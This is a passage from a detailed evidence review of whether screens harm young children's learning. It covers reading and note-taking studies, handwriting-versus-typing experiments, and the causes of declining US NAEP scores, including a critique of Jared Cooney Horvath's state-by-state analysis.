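In the earlier studies, the gap between paper and screen clearly depended on time limits and the type of text. People who read at their own pace did almost as well on a screen as on paper, and the seven comparisons that used only stories found no gap. Scrolling seemed to widen the gap, though that could be chance. None of these patterns held up on tablets and e-readers, where time limits hardly mattered and the paper advantage was, if anything, larger for stories. It is therefore too early to tell teachers that tablets are fine for stories but bad for science.

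Age did matter on handheld devices. University students understood less on them than on paper, while school pupils did about equally well on both. The result for school pupils comes from only 11 comparisons across primary and secondary schools, with a 95 percent interval of −0.14 to 0.25. The paper advantage also appeared only when people took part individually, not in groups. These may be the same pattern if researchers tended to test schoolchildren in their classes and university students alone in a laboratory.

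Other results for schoolchildren are mixed. Salmerón and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies with Turkish texts in which fourth graders did far worse on screens (−0.84, from six comparisons), about twice the gap for fifth and sixth graders. They also cite a large Norwegian study in which ten-year-olds scored lower on a reading test when they took it on a computer. But *An investigation of the effects of different text formats* (2025) found no significant difference between printed and on-screen textbook passages among children aged 11 and 12. Delgado and colleagues review two older meta-analyses of tests from kindergarten through twelfth grade. One found a paper advantage of 0.08 in reading, and the other found none.

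Researchers have also studied whether children who read more on screens in their free time are better readers. Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón (2023), in *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off*, found almost no relationship overall and a negative one in primary and middle school. These are correlations, and the negative one may arise because children who find books hard prefer to read online.

### Picture books for children who cannot yet read

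Most kindergartners listen to a story while they look at the pictures, so silent reading is the wrong test for them. *A Comparison of Children's Reading on Paper Versus Screen* (Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus, 2021) combined 39 studies of 1,812 children aged one to eight, most of them four or five. Each study compared a paper book with a digital version of the same story and tested the children's understanding of the story, their learning of new words, or both.

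Overall, children understood the stories about equally well on paper and on screen (−0.07, from 26 studies), but the results varied widely with what the digital version added. When it added only a recorded voice or highlighted text, children understood less than they did from the paper book (−0.22). When it added material that explained the story, they understood slightly more (0.17). In one such book, *Elmo Goes to the Doctor*, a child can tap each character in the waiting room to find out why they are there.

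Some digital books include extras that have little to do with the story, such as games or a dictionary. Furenes and colleagues cite studies suggesting that games in story apps draw children's attention away from the plot, but they did not calculate separate effects for games or sound effects. An earlier meta-analysis they discuss found that animated pictures, music and sound could help children learn from digital stories, though it also included film and television. A built-in dictionary had no clear effect on understanding when it was the only addition. In three studies that combined a dictionary with story material, the digital book did somewhat worse than paper, though the difference could be due to chance.

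Across 18 comparisons, children learned more new words from digital books than from paper ones (an effect size of 0.20), and the advantage was larger when the digital book's only addition was a dictionary (0.49, from four comparisons). Adjusting for small studies that may have gone unpublished cuts the overall vocabulary effect to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

An adult reading along could matter as much as the book. In seven studies, an adult helped the child with the paper book by answering questions or talking about the pictures, while the child used the digital book without that help. The paper book did better by 0.22, but these studies compared an adult with software at least as much as they compared paper with a screen. When children had the same amount of adult help in both formats, digital books with good story material did better than paper by 0.20, although only five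 studies made that comparison.

In nine studies in schools, children understood the book better on paper (−0.28), while studies in homes and laboratories found no reliable difference. Furenes and colleagues suggest that this is because school sessions were mostly in groups, and a book designed for one child to tap does not work well for a group. They also found a paper advantage in studies that included low-income families, but not in studies of mainly middle- and high-income families. Studies were not randomly assigned to schools or homes, so differences in the books, the children or the amount of adult help may explain part of the school result. In many of the studies, the person testing the children also knew which version they had read.

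### Notes on a laptop

The note-taking claim goes back to Mueller and Oppenheimer's *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard* (2014). University students watched recorded TED talks, took notes by hand or on a laptop, then answered questions. The laptop users wrote more and copied more of the speaker's exact words but did worse on questions about concepts. The proposed explanation is that a typist can keep up with a speaker without thinking much about the content, while a person writing by hand has to select and rephrase.

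*Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet* (Urry, Crittle and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first of those experiments with 74 people on laptops and 68 writing by hand. The laptop users again took longer notes with more of the lecturer's exact words, but this time the two groups' quiz scores did not differ reliably. Pooling eight similar studies also showed no reliable difference. These results count against both the original finding and its proposed explanation, because if copying word for word weakened learning, the laptop users should have scored lower. The team concluded that students "may not need to ditch the laptop just yet" (quoted by Young for the British Psychological Society).

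Participants in the replication had no chance to study their notes before the quiz, as students normally would. Handwriting may have more of an advantage when students can review their notes. Horvath's *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee gives a pooled effect of −0.21 for typed notes from four meta-analyses, and −0.42 from one of students who could review their notes. The larger figure rests on nine studies, and the four meta-analyses probably share some of their studies. Still, if these figures are right, Weingarten's claim about notes is reasonable for university students, though not as settled as she made it sound.

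The youngest note-takers in this research are the seventh, eighth and ninth graders in *Conceptual Replication of Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014)*. They did worse on a test about a TED talk after taking notes on a laptop, with an effect of 0.34 in favor of handwriting. Pupils of that age write fluently enough to take notes while listening, but a six-year-old who is still learning to form letters has no attention to spare for rephrasing a lecture. The note-taking studies therefore provide no evidence for or against screens in the early grades.

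### Learning letters with a pencil or a keyboard

There is better evidence on the more basic question of whether children learn letters better by writing or typing them. BOLD's *Handwriting versus typing for children's literacy* describes a French experiment in which children aged three to five learned letters by copying them by hand or typing them. After three weeks, the handwriting group could recognize more letters.

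Children may already have seen some of those letters at home. Ibaibarriaga, Acha and Perea (2025), in *The impact of handwriting and typing practice*, avoided this problem by teaching letters that none of the children knew. They recruited 50 children in the last year of kindergarten at a school in Spain's Basque Country. The children were about five and a half and could not yet read, although they knew most of the Spanish alphabet. They learned nine Georgian and Armenian letters, each paired with a Spanish sound, and then 16 invented words spelled with those letters, such as "tofe" and "leso".

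The researchers randomly assigned the children to four groups of 12 or 13. One group copied the letters by hand and another traced them over dotted outlines. The other two groups typed them on a special keyboard, one seeing the letters in one font and the other in two. Every child looked at a letter, heard its sound, repeated the sound and reproduced the letter, 12 times for each letter. The next day they practiced each word six times in the same way. They took the tests straight after practicing.

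| Test | Copying by hand | Tracing | Typing, one font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the sound of each letter | 99% | 85% | 74% |
| Writing each letter after hearing its sound | 74% | 56% | 25% |
| Picking the letter out of four shapes | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| Reading the invented words aloud | 82% | 62% | 36% |
| Writing the invented words | 87% | 52% | 4% |
| Choosing the correct word from two | 63% | 61% | 51% |

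*Source: Ibaibarriaga and colleagues. Guessing would give 25% on the test with four shapes and 50% on the test with two words.*

With the groups combined in pairs, the children who wrote by hand named 92 percent of the letters correctly and the children who typed named 76 percent, or about 8.3 letters out of nine against 6.8. The gap in writing the letters was much wider, at 65 percent against 28 percent.

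The writing tests favored the handwriting groups, because every child took them with a pencil and the typing groups had never drawn the letters. A test of finding letters on the keyboard would presumably have favored the typists. Naming the letters is a fairer measure because neither kind of training gave an obvious advantage, and the handwriting groups still did better. They were only slightly better at recognizing the letters by sight. The figures for reading words aloud should be treated with some caution, because the paper gives identical averages for a check halfway through the session, which may be a mistake in one of the two columns. The experiment had about a dozen children per group, one school and no later test, so it can't show how large the benefit would be in ordinary lessons or how long it would last.

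Researchers have proposed two main reasons why writing by hand might help. The first is motor memory, since drawing a letter takes a sequence of movements that matches its shape, while pressing a key feels much the same for every letter. The second is variety, since a child's handwritten copies all come out a little different, which may teach the child what all versions of a letter share. Ibaibarriaga and colleagues chose their four groups to separate these explanations, and two of their results favor motor memory. Children who traced letters, which involves the movement but produces nearly identical copies, did better than those who typed. Seeing a second font also did little for the typists, who named 77 percent of the letters with two fonts and 74 percent with one.

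Variety may still contribute, since children who copied freehand named more letters than those who traced. In an earlier experiment by Li and James, summarized by Ibaibarriaga and colleagues, five-year-olds learned Greek symbols by copying, tracing or looking at them. Children who only looked at several versions of a symbol made fewer recognition errors than children who traced a single printed version. Brain scans of four- and five-year-olds also showed more activity in regions associated with letters when children looked at letters they had copied freehand than at letters they had traced. The scans fit both explanations and do not show that the children read any better.

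The evidence is mixed for whole words. Kiefer and colleagues found that five-year-olds in Germany read and wrote words better after learning the letters by hand. Mayer and colleagues taught German children aged four to six with a pencil, a stylus on a tablet or a keyboard. They found that the pencil helped with recognizing letters but was no better than the keyboard for reading or writing words. Ouellette and Tims found that second graders learned to spell invented words equally well by handwriting or typing, and that those who already typed well learned more from typing. In *Learning by writing*, Cerni, Lonciari and Job (2025) review this research and conclude that handwriting has a clear advantage for letters but not for words. They count *The effect of fine motor skills, handwriting, and typing on reading development* (Suggate, Karle and Kipfelsberger, 2023) among the studies that found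 no significant difference.

Cerni and colleagues also tested 36 Italian middle school pupils, half of them with dyslexia. The pupils learned invented words paired with pictures, some by hand and some by typing. Pupils with dyslexia remembered the spellings and the pictures better after typing, perhaps because forming the letters took up attention they needed for the spelling. These pupils were much older than kindergartners, but the result gives some support to the special-needs exception in Weingarten's plan.

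### Why screens might weaken reading

Motor memory can explain an advantage for writing by hand but not for reading on paper. The most common explanation for the reading results is the shallowing hypothesis, that people get used to skimming short posts and messages on screens and then skim harder texts on screens too. Some laboratory results fit this well. In experiments that Delgado and colleagues describe, students working under time pressure on a computer overestimated how much they had understood and scored lower than students working on paper. The difference disappeared when students had unlimited time, or when they had to write down keywords that summed up the text, which forced them to read more carefully. *Reading from paper compared to screens*, a 2019 meta-analysis, also found that people judged their own performance more accurately on paper, although they took about as long to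 read in either format.

Other findings fit the skimming hypothesis less well. Skimming should do the most damage on questions that require readers to draw inferences, but neither Delgado and colleagues nor Salmerón and colleagues found a larger gap on those questions. Evidence on whether the paper advantage is growing is also inconsistent. The advantage increased by about 0.01 a year in studies from 2000 to 2017, whereas it should have shrunk if people only needed practice with screens. Studies of tablets and e-readers from 2012 to 2022 show no such trend. The hypothesis also depends on years of scrolling and messaging, so it can't easily explain why kindergartners, who haven't had those years, understand less when they listen to a plain digital picture book.

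For young children, having to handle the device may be a better explanation. Furenes and colleagues point out that a child who has to tap, swipe and look for things to press has less attention left for the story. In some studies of shared reading, parents and children talked more about the device and less about the plot, and parents pushed the child's hands away from the screen. But in one experiment, three- and four-year-olds looked away more often during the paper book than during the digital one.

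Messages, games and other websites also distract readers, and *Distractions in digital reading* cites a meta-analysis in which people reading on paper coped better with interruptions. Delgado and colleagues compared matching texts without links, so such distractions can't explain much of the −0.21 effect they found. The distractions would add to that effect in a classroom where children can switch to a game or, like the kindergartners mentioned earlier, find their way to YouTube.

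### What reaches children under eight

The note-taking experiments included no children younger than about twelve. The research on silent reading did, but Delgado and colleagues had only eight comparisons for grades one through six combined, and Salmerón and colleagues grouped primary pupils with teenagers. Neither meta-analysis gives a separate result for first or second graders. A second grader who reads fluently may well understand a page slightly better on paper, but that is an extrapolation from older readers.

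Two sets of studies cover the early grades. The picture-book studies suggest that a teacher reading a paper book with a group is better than a plain digital version, but that a well-designed digital book can match or beat paper when a child has the same adult help with both. The letter experiments suggest that typing is a poor replacement for handwriting when children first learn the alphabet. This is a stronger argument for keeping pencils in kindergarten than for removing tablets, since many young children tap and listen on their devices rather than type. None of the experiments tested whether 20 minutes a day on a tablet harms children who also have books, pencils and a teacher who reads to them.

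## The fall in American test scores since 2013 and its proposed causes

Weingarten also pointed to national test scores, which rose for about two decades and then fell while schools were buying laptops and tablets. Researchers disagree about why the scores fell.

### Two decades of gains, a decade of losses

Stanford University's Sean Reardon told Turner (2026), in *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID*, that mathematics scores rose so much between 1990 and 2013 that the average fourth grader in 2013 could do what the average sixth grader could in 1990. Reading improved less. The table shows average scores on the main NAEP tests.

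| Test | First result | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 213 | 242 | 241 | 236 | 237 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 263 | 285 | 282 | 274 | 274 |
| Grade 4 reading | 217 | 222 | 220 | 217 | 215 |
| Grade 8 reading | 260 | 268 | 263 | 260 | 258 |

*Scale of 0 to 500. The first results are from 1990 in mathematics and 1992 in reading.*

Mathematics scores fell in 2015 for the first time since 1990, by 1.3 points in fourth grade and 2.4 in eighth, according to Brookings' *Did the Common Core assessments cause the decline in NAEP scores?* Between 2013 and 2019, eighth-grade scores fell 3 points in mathematics and 5 in reading, while fourth-grade scores fell only 1 and 2. Few kindergartens had one-to-one device programs when the 2019 fourth graders started school, so tablets in the early grades can't explain much of the decline through 2019.

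Scores fell much more steeply among pupils who were already struggling than they did on average. James Wyckoff, in *Puzzling Over Declining Academic Achievement*, reviewed more than 30 years of national and state results. The eighth-grade mathematics score at the 10th percentile, which nine in ten pupils beat, fell by 0.17 standard deviations between 2013 and 2019. The highest scorers largely held steady, and the gap between top and bottom widened in 49 of the 50 states. EdSurge (2025) reported that 40 percent of fourth graders were below NAEP's "basic" level in reading by 2024. A fourth grader at that level can use context to work out what a word means.

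Wyckoff also estimated how much of the fall after 2019 continued a trend from before the pandemic. The lowest-scoring eighth graders lost 12.0 points in mathematics between 2019 and 2024. They would have lost 5.6 points if the 2013–2019 trend had continued, so that trend could account for 47 percent of the loss. This estimate assumes that the decline would have kept the same pace for another five years, which nobody can check, and it applies to the group whose scores were falling fastest. The same method applied to the fourth-grade averages in the table attributes only about a fifth of the loss in mathematics since 2019, and a third of the loss in reading, to the earlier trend. The pandemic years therefore matter more for young children than the phrase "decade-long decline" suggests.

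### The Education Scorecard

On May 13, 2026, two weeks before Weingarten's speech, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth released the Education Scorecard's *From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery* (2026). It uses a Stanford database covering roughly 70 million pupils in grades three to eight from 2009 to 2025, according to Donald (2026) in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*. The Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026) lists 12 states excluded from the findings, which leaves 38 states and the District of Columbia. Miller, Paris and Mervosh (2026) count 40 states in *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’*.

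Each state chooses its own annual test, so scores from Ohio and Texas can't be compared directly. NAEP is the same test nationwide, but it produces results for only a few large districts. The researchers combine the two. If a district's fourth graders score half a standard deviation above the Ohio average on Ohio's test, the researchers in essence place that district half a standard deviation above Ohio's fourth-grade average on NAEP. They can then compare it with districts in Texas.

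This method makes the Scorecard very useful for comparing districts, but the Scorecard does not independently confirm the national decline. Chalkbeat's *Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores* (2026) explains that the Scorecard's main trends come from NAEP, except for the change from 2024 to 2025, when the researchers had only state tests. State tests tend to show more positive trends than NAEP. The Scorecard's "first signs of a turnaround in reading" appear in that same year, so the change of test may explain some of the improvement.

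Reading scores in 2025 were lower than ten years earlier in 83 percent of districts, and mathematics scores were lower in 70 percent, in rich and poor areas alike. On average, reading scores fell as much per year from 2017 to 2019 as from 2019 to 2022, the period that included the school closures. Mathematics scores began to recover after 2022, most strongly in the richest and poorest districts. The researchers estimate that without federal relief money the average high-poverty district would have made no progress. Districts spent some of that money on devices, which makes it hard to argue that more technology always means lower scores. But they also spent it on tutoring and summer school, and the estimate doesn't separate these uses.

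Absence from school explains less of the fall in scores than one might expect. In 2024–25, 23 percent of pupils were chronically absent, up from 15 percent before the pandemic. The researchers calculate that returning to the old rate would have added 0.03 to 0.05 grade levels to the recovery, or one to two weeks of school.

### Accountability, phones and other suspects

Thomas Kane of Harvard, who co-wrote the Scorecard, and his colleagues emphasize weaker school accountability and the growth of social media as possible causes of the decline before 2020. Wyckoff examines both, along with spending cuts, new academic standards and changes in who attends school.

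The accountability argument starts with No Child Left Behind, a 2002 law that required schools to raise test scores or face penalties, which could include a major restructuring. Its goal was for every pupil to be proficient by 2014. The Obama administration began excusing states from the law's requirements in 2011, and 38 states had waivers in the 2012–13 school year. Congress replaced the law in 2015. States then identified far fewer schools as needing improvement, which Kane compared to "turning off the smoke alarm" in an interview with Schwartz (2026), in *The U.S. Is in a ‘Learning Recession.’ Is NCLB’s End to Blame?*

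The timing fits this explanation, and there is some evidence that pressure on schools had helped raise scores. Kane says it is "harder to determine" whether accountability played a role in the decline. One difficulty is that accountability had seemed to raise mathematics scores more than reading scores, while the most persistent recent losses are in reading. Scores have also fallen in other countries, which never had the American law. Critics also say that the law encouraged teaching to the test and left less time for subjects such as art and social studies.

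Social media could explain why other countries' scores fell too. The share of American teenagers who said they were online "almost constantly" rose from about one in four in 2014–15 to nearly half by 2022. International data show that pupils who spend seven or more hours a day on social media score lower than those who spend one to three. This is a correlation, and pupils may turn to their phones because they are doing badly at school. Wyckoff finds that the steepest declines came around the time smartphone access among adolescents passed 70 percent, but he also sees a problem with this explanation, because phones spread everywhere while results varied widely between states. Mathematics scores for low-achieving eighth graders fell by more than 0.30 standard deviations in 14 states and rose modestly in six.

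Another problem for the social media theory, as Chalkbeat points out, is that scores have dropped even in early grades, where few children use social media, although young children's use of screens in general has grown. Early studies of school phone bans have found small positive effects on achievement, which suggests that phone use during the school day explains only a little of the decline, but these bans don't limit phone use outside school.

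Wyckoff's summary gives an estimated share of the decline for only one cause, spending cuts. After the 2007–09 recession, spending per pupil fell by about $1,000 nationally and by more than $2,000 in some states. Research he cites suggests that these cuts explain roughly a quarter of the decline in eighth-grade mathematics scores from 2009 to 2019, particularly in districts that cut teaching staff or professional support. The estimate does not cover reading or fourth grade. The education analyst Chad Aldeman objects that "the timing isn't right," because spending recovered during the 2010s while scores fell. Center of the American Experiment's *How relaxing school accountability has hurt academic achievement* sets out his argument.

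Cuts can affect scores years later, which is a reasonable answer to Aldeman. Education Next's *Could the Disappointing 2017 NAEP Scores Be Due to the Great Recession?* makes this case. Most eighth graders who took the test in early 2017 had started kindergarten in 2008, as the financial crisis hit, and spent their first years of school when budgets were tightest. Any effect of kindergarten tablets on scores would be delayed in the same way.

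The Common Core, a set of shared reading and mathematics standards that most states adopted from 2010 on, is another proposed cause because of its timing. Wyckoff says that its introduction often caused short-term confusion over curriculum, tests and teacher training, and that fourth-grade reading scores fell in some states during early adoption. But confusion ought to fade after a few years, and scores kept falling. Alaska, Nebraska, Texas and Virginia never adopted the standards, yet the gap between high and low scorers must have widened in at least three of them, since it widened in 49 states.

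Changes in enrollment can lower an average even if no child learns less. Suppose 10 percent of pupils are still learning English and score 30 points below their classmates on average. If their share rises to 15 percent and nobody's score changes, the overall average falls by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. Wyckoff says growing numbers of English learners and pupils with disabilities probably contributed to larger declines in some states. However, both groups have been growing since 2000, and scores rose until 2013, so enrollment can't easily explain why they then began to fall.

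Wyckoff concludes that several causes probably overlapped, in combinations that varied by state, and that there is too little evidence to rank them. The large differences between states count against any explanation that relies on a single national change. Scores peaked in the early 2000s in some states but not until the mid-2010s in others.

### "The same correlation"

Wyckoff's five causes do not include school-issued laptops or tablets. Weingarten nevertheless cited the Scorecard in support of Horvath, who had compared state scores before and after schools adopted digital tools. She said the Scorecard "identifies the same correlation."

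This is only partly right. The Scorecard does show that scores stopped rising and began to fall in the 2010s, as Horvath says, but the technology its authors suspect is social media on teenagers' phones. The Harvard summary names social media and cell phones and never mentions devices that schools hand out. The report's official web page likewise lists phones, social media and absenteeism among the factors under study. Anne Lutz Fernandez, who taught English in secondary schools until 2024, blames technology for much of the decline. In *What Does a “Learning Recession” Mean?*, she criticized the Scorecard's authors for ignoring "the tech pushed on teachers and students by schools."

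Some of the confusion may come from news coverage. Miller and colleagues wrote in The New York Times that the decline coincided with "the rise of smartphones, social media and personalized school laptops," but the journalists added the laptops to the causes that the Scorecard had named. The newspaper was right about the timing, but all three spread in the 2010s, so timing alone can't distinguish among them as possible causes.

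Weingarten could more accurately have said that the Scorecard finds a similar decline and links it to social media. That would have been a good argument for the phone bans the AFT supports, but a weak one for taking iPads away from kindergartners. She also left out the other main cause the Scorecard suggests, the retreat from test-based accountability. Elsewhere in the speech, she criticized Democrats who want to "resurrect the failures of high-stakes testing."

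### The nine-year-olds of 2025

Two weeks after the speech, on June 10, 2026, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) published results that are more relevant to young children. They come from NAEP's long-term trend tests, a separate series that has kept nearly the same content since the 1970s. NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) reports that about 15,000 nine-year-olds took the tests between January and March 2025, and about 16,000 thirteen-year-olds between October and December 2024.

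Nine-year-olds' scores in both reading and mathematics were 4 points higher than in 2022. Low scorers gained the most, while the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (2026) reports no significant change among high scorers. Thirteen-year-olds' scores had not changed significantly since 2023. Their mathematics average was almost 10 points below its pre-pandemic level, and their reading average was about the same as in 1971.

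NCES's *Key Findings 2025 Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2026) reports results separately for nine-year-olds in fourth grade and those in third grade or below. Counting back from 2024–25, the fourth graders would have been in kindergarten in 2020–21 and the third graders in 2021–22. The table applies the same calculation to the two earlier groups of nine-year-olds. Fortune (2026) reports the score declines between 2020 and 2022.

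| When tested | In kindergarten | When schools closed in March 2020 | Reading, compared with 2020 | Mathematics, compared with 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2015–17 | Third or fourth grade | – | – |
| Early 2022 | 2017–19 | First or second grade | 5 points lower | 7 points lower |
| Early 2025 | 2020–22 | Not yet in kindergarten | No significant difference | 4 points lower |

*Kindergarten years assume that children did not repeat or skip a grade.*

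The nine-year-olds tested in 2025 started school just as districts were issuing tablets and laptops to students of all ages, and some attended kindergarten online from home. They have very likely used devices more than any earlier group of nine-year-olds to take the long-term test, yet they read about as well as the children who were in kindergarten in 2015–17, when fewer young pupils had a school device. The thirteen-year-olds, whose scores have stalled, were mostly in kindergarten between 2016 and 2018. If kindergarten tablets were the main cause of the national decline, one would expect the younger group to be faring worse than the older one.

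The comparison has limits because the pandemic was harder on the older group. They were in second or third grade when schools closed, and by 2024 many had also used phones and school laptops for years. Their results don't rule out harm from devices in the later grades.

The nine-year-olds' recovery also doesn't show that their devices were harmless, because other changes could have raised their scores. *Reading and Math Scores Rise for Younger Kids, Stall for Teens* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that more than 40 states passed laws or policies on evidence-based reading instruction in about five years, many of them aimed at struggling readers. These children also had fairly normal second and third grades, unlike the 2022 group. If, for example, better reading lessons added 3 points and tablets took away 2, the average would rise by 1 point, and nobody could tell from it that the tablets had done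 harm. The evidence for the reading laws is only suggestive. Every state whose reading scores improved in the Scorecard between 2022 and 2025 had broad reforms, but so did Arizona and Florida, whose scores didn't improve.

Nine-year-olds' mathematics scores were still 4 points below the 2020 level, which might reflect a disrupted kindergarten year, too much time on apps or something unrelated to either. To learn whether tablets affected these scores, researchers would need to know how much each child had used one and compare otherwise similar children.

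The switch to testing on screens can't be the whole explanation for the decline in scores on the main NAEP tests. Those tests went digital in 2017, and some children may have struggled with the device rather than the questions. But scores on the long-term NAEP tests, which are still on paper, have also fallen since 2012, more sharply after the pandemic, though younger children's scores have recently improved.

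Recent reading results differ between the two tests, however. On the main NAEP test in early 2024, fourth-grade reading fell to 215, its lowest level in more than 20 years. Both those children and the nine-year-olds who did well a year later had started school around the time of the mass device buying. The results don't contradict each other, because only the earlier group had missed the end of kindergarten and the two tests use different questions. But someone could easily support either side of the argument about screens by citing only one test. "One data point is not a trend," Scott Marion, a member of NAEP's governing board, told Schwartz about the 2025 gains.

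The next main NAEP results are due in early 2027. Most of the fourth graders tested started kindergarten in fall 2021, after schools had reopened, so school closures should distort their scores less than those of the fourth graders before them.

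## Jared Cooney Horvath's case against classroom screens

Horvath blames falling scores on school-issued devices, which neither Wyckoff nor the Scorecard lists among the likely causes. Weingarten relied on him more than on any other researcher. Horn (2026) complains in *Hot takes blaming edtech lack nuance* that state legislators are "lining up behind [Horvath's] work" to ban technology in schools.

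### The book and the Senate testimony

Horvath told Hess in *Is Ed Tech Making Schools Worse?* that he started teaching in the early 2000s, earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Melbourne and spent ten years in academic research. He self-published *The Digital Delusion* in 2025, and Chalkbeat reported that a major publisher planned to reissue it in summer 2026. He also runs an education consulting company, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, as his critics in the software industry do in theirs.

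Horvath opened his testimony to the US Senate's commerce committee on January 15, 2026, by claiming that today's children are "less cognitively capable than we were at their age." The video has drawn more than 2 million views, and the education historian Diane Ravitch (2026), in *Jared Cooney Horvath Tells Congressional Committee How Screen Time Impairs Learning*, urged her readers to watch it. His claim rests partly on IQ scores, which rose by about six points a generation during the 20th century and have since fallen in several rich countries. Carl Hendrick, who reviewed Horvath's book favorably in Education Next's *A Latter-Day Luddite Pulls the Plug on EdTech*, says researchers still dispute why scores fell.

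Horvath also says that schools were doing well until the devices arrived. Wexler objects in *Has Technology "Broken" an Education System That Was "Just Fine"?* that gaps between rich and poor American pupils had been widening for decades before 2010.

Horvath has taken different positions on bans in different settings. When someone at the hearing asked how to improve educational technology instead of banning it, he compared this to asking how to "make anthrax better," according to Sparks in *Edtech is worth fighting for (1 of 2)*. In his written testimony, which is milder, he asks Congress to require independent trials before large purchases and to set age-appropriate limits on screen time in federally supported early education programs. He also told Hess that software can help when it drills well-defined skills or gives children with learning disorders extra practice. Naming letters and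 adding small numbers are well-defined skills, so his exceptions cover a good part of what kindergarten apps do.

Some of the most striking figures in Horvath's testimony have little to do with small children. He writes that a quarter of "our children" spend more than four hours of the school day on screens, while children in the early grades typically spend well under one. He also writes that students are off task for up to 38 minutes of every hour on classroom devices, citing a 2014 paper called *Unregulated use of laptops over time in large lecture classes*.

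### An inflection year for every state

At the hearing, Horvath said that a state's NAEP scores level off and then fall after it adopts one-to-one devices. In March 2026 he published the analysis behind this claim, along with a correction. He explains in *When Correlation Repeats Across 50 States* that he had misspoken, and that his dates mark "broader, statewide digital adoption" rather than one-to-one programs.

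No central record shows when each state's schools went digital, so Horvath assigned each state an "inflection year", when state law or the state's accountability system first required routine computer-based testing or online coursework. Where no single rule set the date, he used the year when most districts had moved to computer-based state tests. Utah's inflection year is 2014, when its adaptive test began. A reader who looked up Ohio, North Dakota, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Oregon commented under the post that all five dates marked the start of online testing, not online teaching.

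The start of online testing is a reasonable clue to when schools bought computers, which they needed for the exam, but a poor measure of how long pupils used them. A school can give a computer-based exam for a few hours each spring and teach on paper for the rest of the year. Horvath (2026), in *Digital Tests Don't Require Digital Classrooms*, recommends almost exactly this, with one to three practice sessions of 10 to 20 minutes shortly before the exam. The start date is an even poorer guide to computer use in the early grades, since the required state tests begin in third grade.

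After dating each state's inflection year, Horvath set that year as year zero and placed the state's NAEP results by how many years before or after it they fell. The 2013 test is year −1 for Utah, but it would be year 3 for a state that went digital in 2010. He dropped the outermost results for Florida, the earliest state, and Texas, the latest, because no other states were available for comparison at those points. He reports that, across the states, scores rose for many years before year zero and then turned toward decline.

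The table sets his four figures beside the national averages given earlier.

| Test | Horvath's figure | National trend up to 2013 | National trend, 2013–2024 | Change in national trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | −1.45 | +1.26 | −0.45 | −1.72 |
| Grade 4 reading | −1.07 | +0.24 | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | −1.81 | +0.96 | −1.00 | −1.96 |
| Grade 8 reading | −1.16 | +0.38 | −0.91 | −1.29 |

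*Points per year. The national trends run from the first result (1990 or 1992) to 2013, and from 2013 to 2024.*

Horvath's figures are probably changes in trend, although they look like yearly losses after the inflection year. His figure for fourth-grade mathematics is −1.45 points a year. Losses at that rate would have totaled 16 points between 2013 and 2024, but scores fell 5. Horvath describes Utah's results as a change in trend. Mathematics scores there rose by 0.76 points a year up to 2013 and fell by 0.39 a year after 2014, which he calls a swing of −1.15.

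The last column of the table shows the figures expected if scores had changed direction in every state in 2013, regardless of when each state went digital. These are fairly close to Horvath's figures, so his averages are about what one would expect from any cause that affected the whole country in the early 2010s, such as school computers, phones, budget cuts or weaker accountability.

### Would scores have turned anyway?

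Horvath compares his method to studies of seatbelt laws. States passed those laws in different years, so if road deaths fell in each state just after its own law passed, the laws were probably the reason. This kind of evidence can be strong, but only if the dates are well spread out and the results change just after each one.

In two hypothetical states, scores rise by a point a year until 2013 and then fall by half a point a year, entirely because teenagers are getting smartphones. One state starts computer-based testing in 2014 and the other in 2016. If a researcher lines up each state's scores around the year its computer-based testing began, both states show mostly gains before that year and only losses after it, even though the tests made no difference. To blame the computers, the researcher would need to find that scores in the second state kept rising until 2016 while those in the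 first were already falling.

Horvath's four averages don't show whether the states that went digital early also saw their scores peak early, and his dates make that comparison difficult. He writes that more than half of the states passed their inflection year after 2012, and many moved their tests to computers in 2015, close to the national peak in scores. The comparison may still be possible because, as Wyckoff found, scores peaked at different times in different states.

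Horvath reports that moving the inflection years one or two years earlier or later made no material difference, which he takes as a sign that the results are robust. But NAEP runs every two years, so a one-year shift often leaves the same tests on each side of the date. And if the dates can move by two years without changing the result, the result can't depend much on exactly when each state went digital, which is the timing the seatbelt argument relies on.

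He answers objections about the pandemic by saying that scores began to fall before 2020 and that he left the 2022 results out of his graphs. In Utah, leaving out 2022 reduces the swing in mathematics only from −1.15 to −1.05 points a year. However, he mentions removing only that test year, and the pandemic's effects lasted longer. The national average in eighth-grade mathematics was 274 in both 2022 and 2024, so dropping only the 2022 result leaves the whole loss in the analysis. That average fell by half a point a year from 2013 to 2019, and by a full point a year from 2013 to 2024.

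NAEP's own move to tablets in 2017 is another complication. Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year's NAEP results?* describes a dispute over whether state trends were still comparable. NCES, which runs the test, said it had gone to great lengths to keep them comparable. Horvath points out that NAEP has kept its original scoring scale, but this doesn't address the switch from paper to screen. He believes pupils score lower on digital tests, but writes that this matters less for NAEP as long as the effect is consistent. It would not be consistent in his own analysis, because for a state that went digital in 2014, all the earlier scores come from paper tests and most of the later ones from tablets. Scores on NAEP's paper-based long-term tests also fell, so the switch can account for only part of the decline.

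Results for individual states are also noisy. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that two-year changes in states' NAEP scores have had a reliability of only 0.38 since 2015, which means that roughly 38 percent of the variation between states in those changes is real and the rest is measurement error. A ten-year trend is steadier than a two-year change, and averaging many states removes much of the noise, but Utah's graph alone is weak evidence.

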